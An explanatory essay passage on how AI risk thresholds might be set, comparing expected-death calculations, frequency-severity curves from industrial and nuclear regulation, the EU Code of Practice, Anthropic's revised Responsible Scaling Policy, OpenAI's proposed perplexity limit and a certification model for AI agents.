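The limit is only as reliable as the estimates used to derive it. Nobody knows how many groups would try, and if the number were 20 instead of two, the limit would be ten times too loose. Testing for such a small effect is also impractical. If 1% of untrained people succeeded at a laboratory task without the model and 1.1% succeeded with it, a trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

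Setting the risk threshold in advance still stops a company from adjusting it to suit the results. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare what it spends on preventing cyberattacks with what it spends on guarding against biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues concede that people may then be under pressure to skew the risk estimate instead. In the example, an employee who wanted to release the model would only have to argue for one group a year instead of two. They suggest having a different assessor estimate each step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single person controls the result. Until estimates improve, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

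It's also unclear what a company should compare its model with. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase, but they warn that each company could behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. Small increases also add up, as they do with software updates. If every new model is allowed to add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk from existing models, 50 releases can add 1 in 2,000.

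Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 agreed more on who should control thresholds than on where to set them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a University of Oxford white paper based on answers from 166 of 379 invited experts, who rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The highest-rated statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and the lowest-rated was that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). The proposal that governments alone should set them scored −0.42.

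Respondents were more divided on the content of the thresholds. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. People outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.70), while people in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, so the survey is poor evidence that experts prefer thresholds to other methods.

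They also distinguish red lines, which are capabilities that no safeguard can make acceptable. A red line is the strictest kind of fixed threshold, whereas an ordinary capability threshold lets the developer continue once it has added safeguards.

### Ten expected deaths or ten million at once

Suppose a model brings a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is

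10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 10 deaths a year,

the same as for a taxi fleet that reliably kills ten people every year. If the model also saves 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, it passes a test of total deaths by a hundred to one. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were just under 1 in 10,000 a year.

An advocate of the aggregate test can accept this result, because refusing the model would lead to 990 more deaths in an average year. But the calculation omits differences between the two kinds of harm. After ten taxi deaths, investigators can find the fault and the regulator can withdraw the fleet. Ten million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and governments and so cause many more, and a regulator could not correct the approval in time.

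The advocate could give larger disasters extra weight, but the decision would then depend on an exponent that measurement cannot determine. If a disaster with N deaths counted as N^1.2, the expected harm would be equivalent to about 250 deaths a year, and the model would still pass. With N^1.3, the figure would be about 1,260, and the model would fail.

Many safety regulators set a separate limit for each size of accident instead. They draw a frequency-severity curve, also called an F/N curve, which plots the number of deaths N against F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit often has the form

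F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ.

An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if a = 1 and a hundred times as rare if a = 2.

HSE's limit for major industrial sites, one accident killing 50 or more people every 5,000 years, gives one point on such a curve. With a = 1, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01, and the limit for 10 million deaths is a one-in-a-billion chance per year. The model's risk is a thousand times that limit, however many lives the model saves. This calculation only illustrates the method, since HSE did not intend its figure for such different dangers.

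A curve with a = 1 still weights every death equally, because it caps expected deaths at 0.01 a year for accidents of any given size. The model fails because this cap is low and the curve permits no offset. Only an exponent above 1 gives extra weight to deaths in disasters.

Regulators have set very different limits on the yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths, according to a review cited by Koessler and colleagues. British authorities considered a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office set its limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

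The American nuclear safety goals, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, instead compare the danger from a reactor with dangers people already face. A nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other causes. If the ordinary risk of accidental death is 5 in 10,000 a year, the first limit is 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also wanted the risk to society to be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, such as coal.

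Nobody can observe such small risks directly, so American nuclear engineers use intermediate limits. Damage to a reactor's core should happen at most about once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material at most about once in 100,000 years. Koessler and colleagues point out that the regulator uses its goals mainly to decide which general requirements plants must meet. They propose using risk thresholds in a similar way for AI, with capability thresholds as the intermediate limits.

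Goals for individual risk would give little protection against a global disaster, though, because they average the risk over everyone alive. If a disaster that would kill ten million of the world's eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 800 million.

| Test | Result for a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10 million deaths |
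|---|---|
| Total deaths, if the model saves 1,000 lives a year | Pass, with 10 expected deaths |
| Nuclear goal for prompt death, applied to the average person | Pass, at about 1/400 of the limit |
| Curve through HSE's figure, a = 1 | Fail, at 1,000 times the limit |
| Curve through HSE's figure, a = 2 | Fail, at 200 million times the limit |

Every row assumes that someone knows the probability. By the rule of three, it would take three million years without a disaster to confirm that the annual probability is below one in a million, so observation is even less useful here than for a statistical certificate of a neural network. Nuclear engineers can build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Koessler and colleagues explain that frontier AI has few past incidents, that researchers have a poor understanding of why the systems fail, and that there may be dangers nobody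 has thought of. Most estimates therefore have to come from modelling and expert judgement.

Suppose analysts calculate a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, or 110 expected deaths a year. More than 90% of that comes from the possible mistake, which is the part the analysts know least about. A regulator could reasonably fall back on a capability limit, which at least depends on something testers can examine.

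### The acceptance criteria in Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act uses training computation as an initial filter, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues approve of using computing power to choose which models to scrutinize, but consider it too indirect a measure of harm to determine whether a model is acceptable.

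The acceptance criteria are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must divide each major danger into tiers, defined by measurable capabilities and, if it chooses, other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The Code requires tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

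The company must then justify how its tiers keep both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must either add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withdraw the model.

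This is a fixed threshold in form, but each company sets its own, as makers of driverless vehicles do in the EU. The Code suggests no number for any of the dangers it covers, so two companies could sign it with quite different limits.

In 2026 developers have applied the criteria mainly through their own safety frameworks and reports. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. They think reports under the Code will be broadly similar to the ones Anthropic now publishes voluntarily. Developers send the Code's reports to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish at most a summary, so outsiders will often be unable to check how a company used its tiers. From August 2026 the Commission can fine developers under the Act, which gives officials some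 power to dispute a company's judgement.

### Anthropic's move from if-then rules to a risk-benefit judgement

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and based it on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have in place a stricter set of safeguards, called an "AI Safety Level". If it did not, the company was to pause training and deployment, however useful the model might be.

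Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in a footnote that made the commitment less firm than it looked. At first, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The rule had some effect while it was in force. Anthropic (2026) reports that the rule pushed engineers to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers, and that the company activated its third safety level in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

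Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and separates what the company will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that even users backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers do not. Its own plans for such models include ambitious security research and detailed logs of AI development. Many of these plans appear in a public roadmap of goals that are explicitly not hard commitments.

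Anthropic has replaced its general rule about pausing with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. The report estimates the risk that remains from each threat, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If the company finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, but continues partly because rivals would create it anyway, it must analyse those rivals, and its board and a separate governance trust must approve the report. The policy has thus moved from a fixed threshold to a benefit-risk assessment, in which the baseline is partly a world where other developers carry on.

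Anthropic will still delay development under some conditions. If it has a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong protections and its own are weaker.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this does not prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish. Government action has been slow, and the highest safety levels might require security that RAND calls "currently not possible".

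Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, so ambiguity alone would not have required a new policy. That approach was practical at the third level, but the burden of the safeguards at higher levels, combined with competition, seems to be the stronger reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

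The argument about competition depends on how much a careful developer's pause would raise its rivals' risk, which nobody has measured. Suppose four careless developers each add 10 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careful one adds 4, for a total of 44. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to 40. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises each rival's risk by more than 10%. That could happen if the rivals had been benefiting from the careful developer's safety research, or following its example while it was among the leaders. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but the policy contains no estimate of the effect, and the company has a commercial reason to believe the effect is large.

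Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an openly weaker policy to a strict one that the company would use a footnote to avoid. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. However, they expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

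Other critics are harsher. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such promises from any AI company. On 18 November 2026, a broad group of scientists, lawyers and technologists declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the danger, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

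The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center specifically cites the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. "Weakened" is a fair description of the promises about future models, though Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. "Quietly" is harder to defend if it refers to February, because Anthropic published the new policy with an account of what had failed.

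The criticism is strongest on who may change the rule. An aircraft manufacturer cannot rewrite the limit on catastrophic failures when a competitor gets ahead, but Anthropic can revise its policy whenever its board agrees, and it lists four further versions between February and July 2026. A threshold that a company can change itself may guide its staff, but it gives outsiders little assurance.

Anthropic has since made a limited pause that no rule required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he asks for laws that would include speed limits on self-improving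 AI and outside evaluators inside companies. Such laws would address both the competition that Anthropic blames for the February change and the critics' complaint that the company can rewrite its own promises.

### OpenAI's perplexity limit and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and measure them partly by perplexity. This is a score from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers usually work with its logarithm, the loss:

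L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where n is the number of fragments in a test and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Better prediction means lower loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's tests on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that models assigned to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% to 47%. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would not cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. This is an if-then commitment like Anthropic's original one, but it would also bind rivals.

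The measure is useful because it produces one number on a continuous scale, and a developer can calculate it before the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress, and quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR who prefers it to computing power. A limit on computing power becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more from the same computers. Tests of particular skills also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

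Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily manipulate it, and that limiting it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

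Two OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss alone would have treated them as equally capable. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since the common limits would also use other measurements, but they would have to rely heavily on those measurements.

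The two companies' scores are not comparable either, because each company tests on its own code. An agreed test would fix this, but it would need protection from manipulation. A company near the limit would want its loss to look high, so it might choose unusually unpredictable code. It would have little reason to cheat in the usual way, by training on the test code, because that would lower its loss and move it closer to the limit. An outside body could choose the code, keep it secret and run the measurement.

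The Rupture Brief found that neither of OpenAI's essays includes an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan raises the idea of independent evaluators working inside the companies. Kaplan's version is better on this point, and it matches the strongest preference in the Oxford survey. Neither version settles where the limit should be. Nobody knows how much more likely a catastrophe is at a loss of 0.70 than at 0.76, so a limit on loss would at first be based on caution and negotiation rather than a calculation of risk.

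### A fixed limit chosen for its total effect

A regulator can also use an aggregate calculation to choose a fixed threshold. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this for a more ordinary technology, AI agents that shop, book or send messages through a person's account on a digital platform. If the platform decides which agents to allow, it can shut out useful ones to protect its business, and developers invest too little in them. If the user decides, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to other people.

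Their solution is a certificate. An agent whose expected harm is at or below a limit K̄ gains access, and the platform cannot refuse it just because it is automated. The platform may still exclude any agent above the limit. Harm falls as the developer invests more, i, in the agent's quality and safety:

K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ × i),

where ρ₀ is the harm without investment and ρ₁ is how effectively investment reduces it. The regulator chooses the K̄ that gives the highest total welfare, which is everyone's gains minus the costs and the expected harm. If the limit is too loose, too much risk remains. If it is too strict, developers do not bother to certify, and the platform regains its veto.

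In their illustration, ρ₀ is 0.15 and ρ₁ is 2, so a limit of 0.05 requires an investment of 1 and a limit of 0.03 requires 2. The developer's cost rises with the square of investment, so the stricter limit costs four times as much. Uncertain measurement also raises the cost. If the certifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and it wants 95% confidence, an agent must reduce its true harm to about 0.034 to pass a limit of 0.05, which triples the cost. Better tests could therefore be worth more to a developer than a looser limit.

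The applicant faces a fixed threshold and cannot argue that its agent is useful enough to deserve an exception. The regulator considers benefits only once, when it sets the threshold K̄ for everyone. This avoids a weakness of Anthropic's new policy, under which the company that wants to release a model also judges whether the model's benefits are large enough.

Zhang and Xu present their numbers as illustrations, and their model suits harms such as privacy leaks and overloaded servers, which are frequent enough to measure. It would transfer badly to catastrophes, because the welfare sum subtracts expected harm, and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths would again count as ten. A regulator of frontier models could add a frequency-severity curve as a constraint:

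choose K̄ to maximise total welfare, subject to F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ for every N.

The constraint would rule out some limits no matter how much welfare they were expected to produce. Officials would still have to estimate F for disasters that have never happened, so they would probably have to enforce the constraint through capability thresholds.
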